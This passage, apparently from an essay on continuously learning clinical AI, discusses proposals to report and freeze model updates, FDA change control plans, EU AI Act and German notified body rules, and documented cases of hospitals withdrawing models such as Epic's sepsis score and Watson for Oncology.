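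The rule detects only changes in what the manufacturer chose to measure. If it measured only the AUC, the total would be 0.01, and no one would learn that the score now misses more elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no general method for choosing the properties or the threshold, and they haven't tested whether such notices change what doctors do. Their proposal is still more practical than stopping a system because it has become incomprehensible, since doctors would learn what has changed in time to allow for it.

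This scheme allows a temporary freeze. The hospital could stop the learning when an update falls outside the agreed limits, when monitoring data stop arriving, or when the reasons change sharply and no one has yet investigated. It could then inspect the system and decide whether to release the new version, roll back or withdraw the score.

### What the rules allow

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change covered by a *predetermined change control plan*. The AHA's *FDA finalizes recommendations simplifying approval process for medical devices that use AI* lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the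 device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each, as long as it follows the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use such plans and called this a missed opportunity.

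The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, although its duties for medical devices haven't begun yet. Three of its articles bear on the experts' proposal:

- Article 14, on human oversight, calls for a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which covers the loop in the sepsis example.
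- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as one if the manufacturer specified them at the first assessment and documented them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say when people should stop a system. Article 26 comes closer, requiring a hospital to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Incomprehensibility matters under this rule only if it creates such a danger. Stopping a system safely also takes some thought. If a hospital switches off a sepsis score and the screen merely shows no alert, a doctor may conclude that the patient is at low risk.

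The German notified bodies, the private organisations that assess medical devices before sale, are stricter about continuous learning. In the 2022 edition of their AI questionnaire, they consider devices that keep learning in the field uncertifiable unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them within the range it has validated. In practice, this is close to the experts' proposal, except that the limit is what the manufacturer has validated.

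There may be no continuously learning diagnostic device on the market. When the FDA published its guidance in December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that the AI devices on sale in the United States were locked, meaning they did not learn during use. No later authorisation of a continuously learning device seems to be public, but this is hard to verify because the FDA's list of AI devices doesn't record whether a device learns during use.

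Some treatment devices already adapt to individual patients. The iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, bases its initial doses on the wearer's weight and then keeps adjusting them to her blood sugar. But its method of adjustment stays fixed, and its adjustments for one wearer don't affect other wearers' pumps, so whether it counts as a self-learning system depends on the definition. The experts' proposal mostly concerns products that hospitals can't yet buy.

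### Why hospitals and manufacturers have stopped models

No published case appears to describe a hospital stopping a clinical model because an update had made it harder to understand. The documented reasons for stopping models are mostly that their outputs were wrong.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues later found that daily alerts at 24 US hospitals using the model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The model hadn't changed, so a rule that stops models from learning would not have prevented the extra alerts. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

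The news site STAT reported in 2017 that a Danish hospital had dropped IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, after finding that its own doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the doctors or the software were wrong, but the hospital had no good reason to prefer the software.

In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. A recall in the United States often means that the manufacturer corrects a device, so not all of these products left the market.

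People can find and challenge a flawed adjustment more easily in a formula they can read. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys work from a blood test, and the standard US equation from 2009 raised the result by 16% if the patient was Black. This made some patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and could delay a place on the transplant list. Doctors and students could see the multiplier and objected to it, and in 2021 two US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. A neural network that had learned the same adjustment could have used it for years without anyone noticing.
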